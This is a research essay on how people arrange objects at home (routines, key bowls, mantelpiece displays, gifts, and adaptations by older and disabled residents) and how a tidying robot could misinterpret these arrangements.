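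In one home the researchers described, the day began with the radio playing on an iPad that had stayed on a bedroom seat overnight. A robot might reasonably move the iPad to a desk to charge, but this would disrupt the first step of the morning routine.

Another of their examples is a spoon in the sink. At a certain time of day, the residents can tell from the spoon that somebody has fed the cats, while a visitor would see only a dirty spoon. If a robot washed it and put it away, the next person into the kitchen might feed the cats again.

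Crabtree and Tolmie suggest that computers might learn to recognise activities from the combinations of things people use, but they expect this to be difficult. Sensors can record that somebody touched a spoon, a bowl and a cupboard door, and when, but not what the person was doing. The study covers two homes belonging to the researchers, so it cannot show how common any particular routine is, but it does show that a familiar object can have a meaning known only to the household.

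### Bowls of odds and ends

Some habitual places look unorganised. Many people in the Netherlands have a *sleutelbakje*, roughly a "key bowl", which also holds pens, coins, paperclips and elastic bands. For *Objects in the Margins*, a Leiden thesis, Piët (2016) interviewed 18 friends and acquaintances at length about these bowls and surveyed 65 people, including the interviewees. When she first asked people why they kept such things together, they struggled to answer and gave as many reasons as there were objects.

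In the interviews, Piët found that some of the contents belonged in the bowl, such as bike lights that people needed when they went out. Other things were there until somebody put them away or threw them out, and some had no set place in the home. Because the bowl was open and in view, residents could drop their keys into it without thinking and find them again. Seeing the other contents reminded them of unfinished jobs.

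One participant put some important keys in a container under her bed so she wouldn't lose them, then forgot she had them. A robot that moved things from an open bowl into closed storage could make an occupant forget them too.

An untidy bowl can also save work, and a bowl that looks neglected may be one that people clear out from time to time. Piët cites Abrahamson's argument that letting things pile up allows people to deal with them together, for example by carrying several things upstairs in one trip. She also describes a study by Dion and colleagues in which people tolerated disorder up to a tipping point, such as things falling off an overfull bathroom sink.

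A robot could sort the bowl one object at a time, putting the coins in a purse, the screws in a toolbox and the bike lights in the shed. Each decision would fit common sense, but the resident, leaving in the evening, would find the bowl empty and have to search for the lights.

Piët's sample is too narrow to show how many households work this way, and she acknowledges that her categories simplify what she saw. But the bowls had much in common. She asked 32 people which things belonged in a key bowl, and 24 of the 29 most typical answers were also in the seven bowls she examined most closely. Some things had ended up in the bowls by accident, though, so a resident may want to keep a bowl as it is without caring about every object in it.

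### What a robot could misread in one look

Suppose a robot tidying the kitchen finds the telephone bill at the front of the table. If it treats the table as the wrong place for paper, it will put the bill in the filing cabinet. But this household leaves bills on the table as a reminder, and a clear table means that there is nothing to pay. The robot can say where the bill is if anybody asks, but people who see a clear table may not ask.

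An algorithm that tries to preserve the resident's arrangement can make the opposite mistake. RLSP might infer from the same scene that the resident likes bills at the front of the table. A robot acting on that reward function could keep putting the bill back after somebody had paid it, even though the resident had put the bill there only as a step towards paying it.

Current tests of tidying robots mostly avoid this problem. In Mao and colleagues' room-tidying task, the robot receives a record of where each belonging should be stored and has to return anything out of place. Unless that record includes temporary places, the correct response to a bill on the table is to file it.

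*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a more cautious robot that clears a desk once nobody is using it. It consults written cleaning rules, sends a notification before it starts, throws away an empty juice bottle, and leaves the laptop and its power bank alone. Deciding what is rubbish is easier than deciding why a useful object is there, but someone might have left even an empty bottle out as a reminder to buy more juice.

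People can sometimes infer a routine from a single look at a room. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From chopped to cooked*, showed people 18 simple kitchens from a computer game and asked whether each was for making tomato salad or onion salad. Their answers had a correlation of 0.97 with other people's estimates of which salad would be quicker to make there. A robot could use the same reasoning to infer that a kettle next to the teapot is there for making tea. This reasoning would not explain the bill left on the table, because its position saves nobody any steps and works only because people see it.

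A robot could also read the bill and find that payment is due on Friday, but the text would not show whether somebody had already paid online and left the paper on the table. A spoon or a roll of film has no such text.

### Watching for longer

A robot that lives in the house doesn't have to rely on one look. Over several weeks, it could see residents leave new bills on the table for a few days and then move them to the cabinet. It could learn that the table is a temporary place for bills, and leave the next one there until a resident moves it.

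In *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) trained a system to learn routines from 60 days of observations in each of three simulated households, so that a robot could fetch or put away objects before anyone asked.

The system did well on recorded data but much worse when it could affect what happened next. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested it with a simulated user who could accept, undo or correct the robot's moves. Its score, which reflects both wrong moves and missed chances to help, fell from 0.63 on recordings to 0.22 with the simulated user. It saved the user a net 2% of their actions, but another 18% became harder because an object was not where the user expected it.

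Another system added about 1.6 user actions for every action the user would have taken without a robot. Once a robot starts tidying, the arrangement it observes is partly its own work, so the systems learned from records that included their own mistakes. A method that Patel and Chernova designed to handle this problem saved 18% of the user's actions and made 12% harder.

Even that result doesn't cover the case of the telephone bill. The simulated user's goals stay essentially fixed and every basic action counts as equal effort, so losing a reminder never makes the user forget a task.

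Some tasks are also too rare for a robot to learn by watching. Crabtree and Rodden mention letters that prompt people to renew their vehicle tax or household insurance. If such a letter comes once a year, a robot that watches for 60 days has about a one in six chance of seeing it arrive, and would see it only once. The robot might treat the letter like other bills, but it would have no similar examples to help it interpret an unusual object by the door.

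Routines also change, sometimes for reasons the robot cannot see. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households of two or three residents in which one person fell ill for ten days. The robot had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody told it about the illness. On the first sick day, with every method tested, the robot looked in the right room first in only about a third of its searches for objects that had moved because of the illness. For example, a glass that was usually in the kitchen was likely to be on the sick person's nightstand. A tidying robot that still followed the old routine might take it away.

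The methods regained accuracy while the resident was still ill, but not all of them retained what they had learned. In three households, the same resident fell ill again 18 days after the first illness began. A simple rule that kept a record of every room where the robot had seen an object lost 59 percentage points of accuracy at the start of the first illness and 31 at the start of the second. Two systems that kept only a language model's written summaries did almost as badly the second time as the first. In the larger test of ten households, the robots' notes contained 426 statements placing an object where it had been put during the illness, and none mentioned that anybody was ill.

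In a separate test, the researchers told the model that a resident was unwell. The model then predicted most of the new locations correctly, but in seven of eight runs it later dropped the explanation from its notes. These results come from simulated homes and a single language model, so another model might do better. They suggest that a robot should keep its old observations, since it cannot predict which will matter when a routine returns.

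In a shared home, the person who moves an object may not be the person who needs it there. According to Hu and colleagues, some robots learn who owns an object by noting who carries it, but one person may bring in everyone's post. Suppose Ann brings in a letter and leaves it beside Joe's plate for him to read. The robot might conclude that the letter is Ann's and that she likes her letters there. If Joe is away for a week, the letter stays beside his plate, and each day that spot looks more like its usual place.

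## Display: objects kept in view for memory, identity and visitors

A letter beside Joe's plate is there so that he will open it, and it can go somewhere else once he has. A wedding photograph is on display simply to be seen, with no task for anyone to complete.

A rough way to tell display from storage and habit is to imagine a robot moving the object into a drawer directly below where it stood. Moving a spare battery would do no harm, because it was only in storage. If the robot moved keys that the resident picks up every morning, the resident might have to hunt for them, because their old spot was part of a routine. A wedding photograph would be as easy to reach as before, but it would no longer serve any purpose because nobody could see it. A display can also fail while the object stays on its shelf, if somebody turns it round or puts a plant in front of it.

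### What people kept on their mantelpieces

The mantelpiece is the traditional place for display in British living rooms, and Hurdley (2006), in *Dismantling Mantelpieces*, studied what people in Cardiff kept there. In 2003 she delivered questionnaires to 450 homes in three areas of the city. She had 145 replies, including a few from a pilot. Respondents sketched their mantelpiece, or the shelf or windowsill they used instead, and labelled the things on it. Hurdley then interviewed people from 29 households and gave cameras to those with mantelpieces so they could photograph the mantelpiece every fortnight for a year.

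| On or above the mantelpiece or its equivalent | Respondents, out of 145 |
|---|---|
| Ornaments | 91 |
| Photographs | 77 |
| Candles or candlesticks | 70 |
| Clock | 58 |
| Mirror on the wall above | 53 |
| Stored objects | 47 |
| Plants or flowers | 41 |
| Cards or invitations | 30 |
| Empty vases | 27 |

About a third of the displays also contained stored objects that nobody had put there to be admired, such as toenail clippers, remote controls, dirty mugs and bowls of screws. A robot that preserved everything on a mantelpiece would therefore keep dirty mugs along with the objects meant for display.

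Residents seemed to make this distinction themselves. When Hurdley asked them to circle words they associated with their mantelpiece, 96 chose "focal point" and 75 chose "display", but only 11 chose "storage". One man left an undeveloped film and a guitar slide out of his sketch, though they may have been put there after he drew it.

People in the same home can also disagree about what a shelf is for. Norah, who was 81, remembered that her mother kept six candlesticks on the mantelpiece and her father liked to put things behind them. When her mother replaced the old kitchen range, she did without a mantelpiece, so he had nowhere to put anything. A robot that inferred a single reward function from the old mantelpiece might have mistaken her father's habit for a preference the whole family shared.

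### Gifts and the people who gave them

Many of Hurdley's interviewees said most of the things they displayed were gifts. A gift is weaker evidence of taste than a purchase, because someone else chose it and the resident may feel unable to get rid of it.

Ruth had a broad shelf covered in teapots. Her daughter had joined a teapot collectors' club and passed on the ones she didn't like, and other relatives then started giving Ruth teapots too. When Hurdley asked what she would save from a fire, Ruth chose the family photographs and a small china dog. Her daughter had bought her the dog on a school trip about twenty years earlier, with nearly all of her four pounds' spending money. A robot that judged importance by shelf space would have wrongly ranked the teapots above the photographs and the dog.

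Another woman, Annette, had asked her parents to stop giving her china ballerinas. She kept the ones she had in a dining-room cabinet with crystal from her former marriage. She called the cabinet a storage area and said the ornaments in her living room reflected her personality better. But she also liked having the crystal on show and thought it a shame to put away things that had cost so much. On camera, both rooms would appear to have ornaments on display.

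A robot can't reliably infer why someone keeps an object from who gave it to them. Hannah kept three ornamental mice from a grandmother she had hated. She said they had no sentimental value, but she thought they were beautiful and had taken them to every flat she had shared with her partner.

The formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan use for implicit choices can represent the difference between a gift and a purchase, if an engineer knows which options the resident had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a resident likes an ornament, and that an ornament she likes has a 0.95 chance of still being on show after two years. If she bought it herself, the chance that it would still be on show if she had stopped liking it is 0.2, so finding it there raises the probability that she likes it to 0.83. If it was a present from her daughter, that chance might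 be 0.8, and finding it on show raises the probability that she likes it to only 0.54.

Relatives can influence what is missing from a display as well as what is in it. Shyam, 74, had just cleared her living-room mantelpiece at her daughter's prompting. She was also giving away the family china so that her daughters would not have to deal with it after her death. A robot that arrived that week might have inferred that she preferred bare shelves.

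### Relationships, memories and the feeling of home

In Finland in 2021, researchers interviewed eight women and five men by video call to explore why people keep things that are in the way. The participants, recruited through social media, were born between 1948 and 1996. The researchers found three kinds of meaning in objects that somebody might call clutter: some embodied relationships, some held personal memories, and some helped make a place feel like home.

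The same object could be clutter to one person and a treasure to another. Some men kept old computers or video games as mementos, although their wives had asked them to cut down. One mother thought her children's cardboard boxes were rubbish until she learned the children were collecting them. A student kept shot glasses she had no use for, because they were presents. One man admitted that the things he kept for the memories annoyed him as well as his wife, so the same person can want both to keep an object and to get rid of it.

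Two of the women had put selected mementos away in boxes. A robot therefore cannot assume that the objects on display are the ones a resident cares about most.

Miller (2018), in *Understanding Clutter*, separates "flowing" clutter, which is on its way somewhere, from "rooted" clutter, which stays put because of its connection with the past. Books waiting to go to a charity shop are flowing, and a box of keepsakes is rooted. Miller argues that people define clutter subjectively and that no object is inherently clutter. The thesis includes a photograph of one participant's collection of dogs' whiskers. Most cleaners would throw away stray whiskers, and a robot trained on their behaviour would probably do the same.

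### Cherished things in Chicago and Los Angeles

The best-known study of cherished possessions is *The Meaning of Things*, a 1981 book by Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Eugene Rochberg-Halton. They interviewed members of 82 families in the Chicago area in 1977 (chapter *The most cherished objects in the home*). Twenty families lived in Rogers Park, at the northern edge of the city, and the others in the neighbouring suburb of Evanston. Canvassers went from door to door to find families with three generations and a range of incomes (appendix *Procedures and interview notes*, Csikszentmihalyi and Halton, 2012).

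The Illinois State Museum's *At Home...in a House Subdivided* lists the objects that each generation most often called special in a 1970s survey of the Chicago area, almost certainly the survey already mentioned. Children most often named stereos, followed by televisions. Parents most often named furniture, and photographs ranked sixth. Grandparents named photographs most often, ahead of furniture and books. According to the museum, children cherished things they could interact with, while grandparents cherished things that encouraged reflection.

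A robot that ranked possessions by how often people handled them would therefore identify the children's favourites more accurately than the grandparents'. A photograph can matter a lot to someone who hasn't picked it up in years. However, survey participants were asked which objects were special, not where they kept them or why.

Archaeologists and anthropologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied objects where people kept them. Arnold, Graesch and colleagues (2017), in *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century*, criticised the Chicago research for directly observing only four families and covering about 15 types of object. Between 2001 and 2005 the researchers visited 32 middle-class families in Los Angeles, all with two working parents and at least one child aged 7 to 12. They mapped each house, photographed its contents, and recorded what everybody was doing at ten-minute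 intervals. Family members also filmed narrated tours of their homes. According to the University of California's *Book documents cluttered paradise of middle class*, the project produced almost 20,000 photographs and 47 hours of tours.

The families displayed an average of 85 photographs per house, and every house had at least ten. They also kept an average of about 20 figurines, vases and similar objects across their entrance halls, living rooms, family rooms and dining rooms, though the number ranged from none to 85. The number of decorative objects in these rooms did not differ significantly with income or education.

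Some of these displays would be easy for a robot to recognise. Arnold and colleagues found that families tended to choose a frame, surface and room that matched a photograph's formality. A wedding portrait was usually large, well framed and on a living-room wall, while a holiday snapshot was more likely to be in a cheap frame on a bedroom shelf. A robot could use this pattern to guess that a framed portrait belongs where it is, at least in Los Angeles. The researchers' colleagues found that large displays of family photographs were rare in Swedish, Italian and Peruvian homes.

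Other objects made sense only with the commentary. One mother showed the camera a lamp with no shade, which had belonged to a grandmother she loved. A robot might have classed it as broken or looked for the missing part. Another family had a vase that the parents had brought back from Peru when they adopted their children. In *Everyday Aesthetics*, Leggett (2007) used the home tours and other footage from 13 Los Angeles houses to study taste, and found that residents leaned towards sentimental art. For many residents, then, an identical-looking replacement would not be as good as the original.

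### Older residents and long-occupied homes

The parents in the Los Angeles study were aged 28 to 58, so it included no older households. Older people's displays often have a longer history. Wahl and Oswald cite a German survey in which nearly a third of people aged 65 and over had lived in the same home for more than 40 years. Older people also spend about three-quarters of their daytime in or immediately around the home, so they have more time to look at the objects on display.

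*Place attachment* is the term researchers use for the emotional, cognitive, behavioural and social bonds that people form with a place. The geographer Graham Rowles described how these bonds develop over many years, as residents come to know a place physically by moving around it, socially through the people there, and autobiographically by remembering what happened in each part of it. "Place becomes a landscape of memories, providing a sense of identity", he wrote in 1983 (quoted in Wahl and Oswald).

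According to Warnes's *Geographical and environmental factors*, Rowles's work that year drew on participant observation with 15 older residents of a declining Appalachian town of about 800 people. It was mainly about how they supported one another. Applying the phrase to objects on a side table is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since Wahl and Oswald also say that cherished objects can represent a resident's past.

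Robert Rubinstein and other researchers have suggested that the home and its contents may matter more in later life because, as frailty keeps people indoors and their friends die, they have fewer other places and relationships to support their sense of who they are. Moving house can weaken that sense further. In *Maintaining the self* (2019), older people who had moved said their possessions gave them comfort and security and helped them look back over their lives.

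A robot should not treat an arrangement as provisional just because the resident moved in recently. If a resident moved into a flat three weeks ago, an algorithm such as RLSP would be working from a short history and would draw only weak conclusions about the ornaments on the windowsill. But those may be the few things the resident chose to keep from a house they had lived in for forty years.

### A present that faces the wall

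Hurdley had a carved wooden face on her own mantelpiece, a present from her young brother-in-law. She found it rather frightening but felt she couldn't get rid of it, so she turned it to the wall, which left a pleasant piece of natural wood on show. She turned it round again if he visited.

A robot with general knowledge of ornaments would probably decide that the carving was the wrong way round and turn its face towards the room. A robot that learned from Hurdley's past arrangements would see the face towards the wall nearly every day of the year and conclude that she wanted it that way. It might then turn the carving back to the wall during the brother-in-law's visit, the one time she wanted the face to show.

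After several visits, a robot that could recognise guests might learn to connect the carving's position with this man, but it would not learn that Hurdley was sparing his feelings. That reason would help it decide what to do if his mother came alone, or if he appeared on a video call with the mantelpiece behind Hurdley. Only Hurdley could give the robot that reason, and she would not want it to ask her in front of him.

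### A pair of glasses nobody wears

In the second case, which is invented, a widow lives alone with a robot that tidies. Her husband died fourteen months ago, and his reading glasses are still on the table beside his chair, where he used to leave them.

A household might keep a dead person's glasses beside a chair in their memory. A robot without the information that the owner has died would probably infer from a single look that somebody reads in that chair and wants the glasses within reach. After watching for several months, it would detect that nobody wears them, and it might classify them as lost property or something to give away.

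The glasses are also difficult for a method that reconstructs past actions. The husband was the last person to put them down, and he left them there out of habit. They may have become a memorial since then without anybody touching them, which would leave no action from which an algorithm could infer the change.

Suppose the robot then sees her lift the glasses, dust the table and put them back in the same spot. She clearly hasn't forgotten them. But she may want them there to remember him by, she may hate seeing them but be unable to face putting them away, or she may be keeping them for a son who has asked for them. If she is keeping them for her son, moving them to a safe drawer would help. If she wants them as a reminder, it would take away something she looks at every day. Only she could explain, and she may not be sure herself.

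### Objects that stay because nobody moves them

One objection to these interpretations is that people often leave things on display out of inertia. Someone puts an ornament on a shelf, stops noticing it, and never has a reason to take it down. If a researcher later asks about it, the resident may give it a meaning that had nothing to do with why it stayed there.

The interviews contain good evidence that some things stay in view through inertia. Belinda, one of Hurdley's interviewees, had a hard little ball of dough marked with a G for "Grandma" on a shelf. Her grandson had made it about two years earlier, and she said that "you just don't see it anymore". Adrian seldom used the clock in the middle of his mantelpiece to tell the time. It was a wedding present, but he could not remember who had given it to him. A father in Los Angeles said "We just ignore it" about a wall that previous occupants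 had painted in psychedelic colours. The family planned to cover it.

But an object can stay on display for a reason, as well as because nobody has moved it. Belinda had put the dough ball on the shelf so that her grandson would feel it was important. He was now five and still visited, and she didn't know whether he looked for it. If a robot threw it away because Belinda had stopped noticing it, he might be upset, and that might upset her too.

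Hurdley argues that interviewer and interviewee together create stories about objects, so what people told her is not a straightforward record of why they kept things. She doubts that Belinda would normally have told a visitor about the dough ball. Another woman, Alison, had a decorative plate that reminded her of her godmother, and said she could tell its story in "any number of permutations" depending on who was listening. The interviewees were also volunteers, who may have cared more than most people about their mantelpieces. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of displayed objects people would miss.

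The photographs that residents took are a useful check on what they said. One woman, Christine, was reluctant to take part because she thought her mantelpiece never changed. Her photographs showed that some objects stayed all year, while cards and decorations came and went for birthdays, an anniversary and Christmas. A robot could learn which objects are temporary from a similar record, but not which of the permanent ones she treasured and which she no longer noticed.

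Explanations can also change. Karen kept an empty photograph frame on her mantelpiece and told Hurdley she was leaving it empty until she found the perfect picture. A robot that put it away as unused would have overridden a deliberate choice. By Hurdley's second interview, Karen had put the frame in a bedroom drawer herself, though she still hadn't found the picture.

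## Adaptations: how disabled and older residents arrange homes to cope

An adaptation to an impairment may work in only one spot, whereas a photograph on display can usually move along the shelf without losing its purpose. For example, if a resident grips a chair halfway to the bathroom, moving it a metre further away makes it useless to them.

In *Environmental Adaptations for Older Adults and Their Families in the Home*, Gitlin (2009) divides adaptations into three kinds. Assistive technology covers equipment attached to the house, such as grab bars, and devices that people use directly, such as canes and wheelchairs. Structural alterations, such as widening a door, change the building. Material adjustments change things that are not permanent, for example by clearing a path, taking up a rug, moving furniture or labeling a cupboard.

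A robot has a good chance of recognising the first two kinds. A grab bar looks much the same in every house, and a robot is unlikely to remove one. Material adjustments are harder to recognise because they use ordinary objects, and a dining chair used as a handhold looks like any other dining chair. They are also the changes residents can most easily make themselves. According to Gitlin, most older Americans who live at home with some difficulty in everyday tasks can get professional help with adaptations only after an acute illness, through a doctor's referral or by paying for it. Many who don't get this help have presumably improvised.

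Some adaptations are there to prevent accidents, so the resident may not seem to need them yet. A robot that sees someone walk steadily past a handhold every day might conclude that the handhold is clutter, although the resident put it there in case a knee gives way.

### The control centre

In *The Elderly in Context* (1985), M. Powell Lawton, who helped develop the competence-press model, used the way impaired people organise their homes to illustrate how someone can accept support at one level and remain autonomous at another. For example, a resident who relies on others for meals might still decide, from one chair, whom to let in and when to telephone a friend.

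*Dimensions of the Meaning of Home in Later Life* (Oswald and Wahl, 2005), citing Lawton's article, describes control centres as places that are usually comfortable, have a good view outside, and are close to the things their occupants need or like to have during the day. Elite Learning's *New York Physical Therapy 36-Hour Ebook Continuing Education*, a training text for physical therapists, gives the example of a chair near the bathroom from which somebody can keep an eye on the home. It has space around it for a mobility aid, remote controls, and a table for food and water.

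During three years of research in Appalachia for *The Surveillance Zone as Meaningful Space for the Aged* (Rowles, 1981), Graham Rowles saw many of the older people he got to know do what he called "setting up". They picked a window with something going on outside and arranged their furniture and supports around it. Peggy, 71, kept her telephone, CB radio, notepads, sewing and television remote within easy reach. When illness kept 89-year-old Bertha in bed, her family helped her rearrange the whole room so that she could reach everything she needed and see her neighbours, the trains and anybody who came to the door.

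Audrey, who was 81 and sometimes unsteady, liked to stand at her front window and lean on the back of a chair. A robot that recorded only where people sat might conclude that nobody used this chair and take it back to the dining table.

Audrey's neighbours also watched her windows. Elvin looked out from his kitchen at about eight each morning to see whether her curtains had opened, and Jean watched for her to open the bedroom drapes. "I couldn't lay in bed sick very long, because they'd find me," Audrey said. A robot that opened the curtains at eight to help would have made this check useless, because the neighbours would have seen open curtains whether or not Audrey was up.

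Small obstructions affected how much neighbours could help. Vicki lived closest to Audrey, but an evergreen tree and the position of the windows blocked her view. She apologised to Audrey for doing less than the others.

These residents had known their neighbours for many years, but people in a block of flats may have nobody watching their curtains. Sitting at a window is more common. Rowles cites a 1974 American survey of housing for older people in which 47% said they spent a lot of time watching people or views from a window.

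Control centres, where residents keep a group of objects around a chair, are weak evidence of impairment, because Oswald and Wahl report that healthy older people have them too. But a robot can recognise that the objects belong together without diagnosing the resident.

### The armchair again

The armchair with the walking frame, pills, post and telephone fits the description of a control centre. The pills may be on the stool because it was the only surface light enough for the resident to pull closer. The telephone is on top of the post, where the resident can see it and pick it up without moving anything else. The post may not belong there, or the resident may be keeping it there to open sitting down.

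The direction a chair faces matters as much as the objects around it. Suppose a resident's chair faces a window, with a walking frame on the left and a side table on the right, and the robot gives the chair a quarter-turn to the right so that it faces the television. The walking frame is now behind the resident, and the side table is in front of their knees. The resident can no longer see who is coming up the path and will find it much harder to stand up, even though the robot moved only the chair and the telephone and pills are still on the same surfaces.

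Moving one small object can also defeat the purpose of the arrangement. If the robot slides the telephone to the back of the table to make room for a cup, the resident may have to stand up to answer it, though an able-bodied person would hardly notice the difference.

### Furniture as a handrail

People who are unsteady on their feet often hold on to furniture. Li and Lee (2026), in *Analysis of Supportive Furniture Behaviors in Age-Friendly Residential Environments*, counted how often this happened in the homes of five older people in Taiwan who lived independently but had lost some physical function. Each observation lasted a full day. The researchers recorded 148 occasions on which somebody used furniture for support:

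| Furniture | Times used for support | Height of the part used |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 55 | 75–85 cm |
| Sofa | 41 | Seat 38–45 cm, arm 55–60 cm |
| Bed | 37 | 30–50 cm |
| Coffee table | 6 | 50–55 cm |
| Chair | 6 | Seat 30 cm, arm 50 cm |
| Dining chair | 3 | Not reported |

On 84 of these occasions, the furniture took a substantial part of the person's weight, usually because they were pressing down on it. People used the dining tables most, possibly in part because the tabletops were at the height that Taiwanese guidance recommends for handrails. The participants used no medical aids during the observations, so they may have leaned on furniture more than they otherwise would. Only five people took part, so the figures show what can happen in a home but not how common it is.

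Some residents join several handholds into a route. Arvidsson Lindvall, Forsberg and colleagues (2020), in *I can manage the challenge*, interviewed 19 people in Sweden who had trouble with their balance after a first stroke. One man, aged 79, described taking hold of a chair, then a door post, then a railing for the rest of the way. If a robot pushed the chair under a table, it would leave a gap at the start of his route, and he might not be able to reach the railing. Another participant felt safer with a path marked in tape in her flat. A cleaning robot might mistake the tape for something decorators had left behind.

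The usual signs of an impairment can be missing from these homes. The Swedish participants used walking aids more outdoors than indoors, so a robot might not see one in use. In *Exploring Context Allows Us to Better Understand Physical Activity*, a study of people who had fallen, some participants held on to their surroundings and some felt too self-conscious to use a walking aid. A resident who refuses a walking frame because of how it looks may depend even more on the furniture.

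A resident may not be able to tell the robot which furniture they use as handholds. *The Influence of Walking Limitations on Daily Life* describes 14 people with late effects of polio, more than half of whom needed some kind of support when walking indoors. One participant always walked where there were walls and tables to hold, and thought this was probably unconscious. If a robot asked to move one of those tables, this person might agree without realizing they relied on it.

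Leaving furniture where it is isn't always safe, though. Li and Lee showed common situations to three experts in interior design and construction, who warned that chairs could slide or tip and that sofas were often too low or too soft to support people well. An occupational therapist might replace a light chair, which is a poor handhold, with a rail. A robot that only removed the chair would leave the occupant with nothing to hold there.

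### Storage that is out of reach

Much of an ordinary kitchen is out of reach for someone who uses a wheelchair. In group discussions with disabled people for *Developing Content for the Food Environment Assessment Survey Tool (FEAST)*, one participant, who could not use high storage for food at home because of a wheelchair, said, "So, I run out of storage room". Five of the six groups named lack of space as a top barrier. Some participants could carry only one thing at a time, which is a good reason to keep food and pans close to where they use them.

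A crowded worktop may be the main storage for a resident who cannot reach the shelves above it. A robot could mistake the jars there for clutter and move them to the empty shelves, leaving the resident unable to get to the food until somebody came to help.

A robot can also wrongly assume that anything within a resident's maximum reach is accessible. *Automated Ergonomic Risk Assessment of Wheelchair Users During Cabinet Interaction* explains that cabinets designed for people who stand make wheelchair users lift their arms out and twist their bodies. Pushing the chair already works their shoulders, which repeated strain can injure. A resident might get a plate from a high shelf once while the robot watches, but be unable to do it three times a day without pain.

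Wheelchair users also need empty floor for turning. In Brenda Marquis's home, a tidying robot might reasonably pick the space her wheelchair needs beside a bed as the best place for a laundry basket.

Low storage doesn't suit everybody who has trouble reaching high. Maguire, Peace and colleagues, in *Kitchen Living in Later Life*, interviewed 48 older people about their kitchens and found that problems with reaching, bending, dexterity and sight all became more likely with age. A resident who can neither reach up nor bend down can use only what is kept around waist height. A robot that had learned to store things low for frail people might move the items on this resident's worktop into the bottom cupboards, where the resident couldn't reach them.

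### Places found by memory and touch

Many blind people keep their belongings in fixed places so that they can find them without searching. They may also add markings they can feel, such as a raised dot on the oven dial or a rubber band around one of two identical bottles. If a robot threw away the rubber band while cleaning, the resident would no longer know which bottle was which, even if the robot hadn't moved them.

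People with low vision often rely on contrast and light. Gitlin lists colour coding, task lighting, a simpler layout and enlarged clocks and telephones among the adaptations that can help them. *Accessible independent housing for people with disabilities*, a review, describes a Thai study of a kitchen designed for people with visual impairments. The study's 10 participants liked the strips of contrasting colour along the edges of the worktop. A resident might get the same effect by keeping white cups on a dark tray, and a robot could easily remove that contrast by putting the tray away.

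Some blind people have already lived with a mobile robot for years. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 people with visual impairments who had used robot vacuum cleaners, 13 of whom had little or no sight. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the machines 4.9 out of 7. Some especially valued the robots because they found cleaning a whole floor harder than other housework.

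A robot that stopped in an unexpected place could be very hard to find. Eleven participants used an app or a smart speaker to make it beep, but this didn't work if its battery had run out. Thomas, who was 79, once had to get down on the floor and sweep his cane around until he found the robot under a table. He would have to search the same way if a tidying robot moved his shoes, because he couldn't make them beep.

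Some participants memorised where the robot vacuum usually got stuck, and some blocked off those places with obstacles. A box in front of the gap under a sofa could therefore be there to stop the vacuum from getting stuck. A second robot sent to tidy the room would probably mistake the box for something that somebody had forgotten to put away.

The interviews also show that correcting a robot can be hard for residents. Seven participants had trouble naming rooms on a map because it appeared only as a picture on a phone. One of them, Jen, suggested putting the robot in a room and telling it the room's name. A tidying robot that displayed its plan as a picture of the finished room would exclude the same people. Bhat and Zhao recruited people who had experience with robots, so their results don't include anyone who had avoided robots altogether.

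### Cues left in view

People with dementia may rely on what they can see to remember what to do next. Gitlin recommends memory boards, labels and colour coding for people with cognitive impairments. She also recommends removing unnecessary objects to help people find their way and to make tasks such as eating at the kitchen table easier.

These two kinds of advice could lead a robot to do opposite things. Suppose a resident's daughter leaves a bowl, a spoon and a box of cereal on the kitchen table every evening to remind her father to have breakfast. A pile of old newspapers is also on the table. A robot following a rule to remove clutter might put everything away, and one following a rule to leave cues in view might keep the newspapers. A therapist would ask which objects help the father eat and remove the ones that distract him.

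Furniture can be a cue as well. The Victorian Department of Health's dementia design guidance, *Furniture and furnishings*, suggests using furniture to make each room's purpose clear and choosing special pieces as landmarks. A resident might find the way to the bedroom by a particular red chair. If a robot swapped it with one from the living room, each place would still have a chair, but the resident would lose the landmark.

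Gitlin warns that even a change meant to help people find their way, such as rearranging the furniture, can disrupt a resident's sense of normality. She advises making only small changes that the client and family accept, with plenty of chances to practise. Most of this is guidance for professionals, so it doesn't show how often families arrange their homes this way. Most trials also tested adaptations together with other kinds of support, so it is hard to say how much any single cue helps.

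### What people living with frailty ask for

Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025) held seven workshops around Britain in 2022, described in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*. They recorded 61 attendances, counting people again if they came to a second session. Just over half were by older people, and the rest were mostly by carers, housing staff and health professionals.

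In the first workshops, the researchers asked what made daily life difficult. They then devised six imaginary robots, regardless of whether anyone could build them, and asked later groups what they thought. One robot, AutoReach, would vacuum, dust and wash hard-to-reach places. Everyone saw some value in it.

Participants said that robots must work in small, cluttered homes and that residents should not have to modify their homes to accommodate a robot. Several older people had moved to smaller homes and worried about how much room robots would take up. Participants also wanted robots to adapt to each user's condition, and some wanted the user to stay in control. They accepted that any robot would sometimes fail, but wanted it to "fail safely". For example, a robot that helps people climb stairs could call for help if it broke down.

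These requests require the robot to adapt to the home. A manufacturer could make tidying much easier by telling residents to clear the floor, keep medicines in one cabinet and leave space around each chair. But people who have squeezed a control centre into a small flat may not be able to do this without losing the arrangement that lets them cope.

Some participants also felt that equipment often looked too medical. Ordinary furniture avoids this problem, so people have a reason to keep improvising even when a professional could supply purpose-made equipment. The participants were a small, self-selected group discussing robots that did not exist, and they may feel differently after living with one.

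### Confidence in the wrong answer

Because adaptations are often unusual, a system trained on typical homes will tend to make its most confident errors about the placements that matter most. If nearly every home in its training data has dining chairs around a table, it will judge with high confidence that a chair in a corridor is out of place. A robot that used APOLLO's margin to decide when to seek a second opinion would not seek one in this case.

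Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10 of 1,000 homes a resident needs a dining chair in the corridor to rest on and keeps one there. In about 20 of the other homes (2%), somebody left one there after using it to change a light bulb. A robot trained on all these homes would learn that 97% have no dining chair in the corridor. But once it finds a chair in the corridor, it should consider only the 30 homes that have one there. In 10 of those, or one in three, the resident needs the chair.

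The difference would become clearer over time. If people put away nine out of ten of the chairs used for changing light bulbs within a week, two would be left, along with the 10 that residents need. A chair still in the corridor after a week would then be an adaptation in 10 cases out of 12. The robot would have been wrong about this chair even though it knew where dining chairs usually go.

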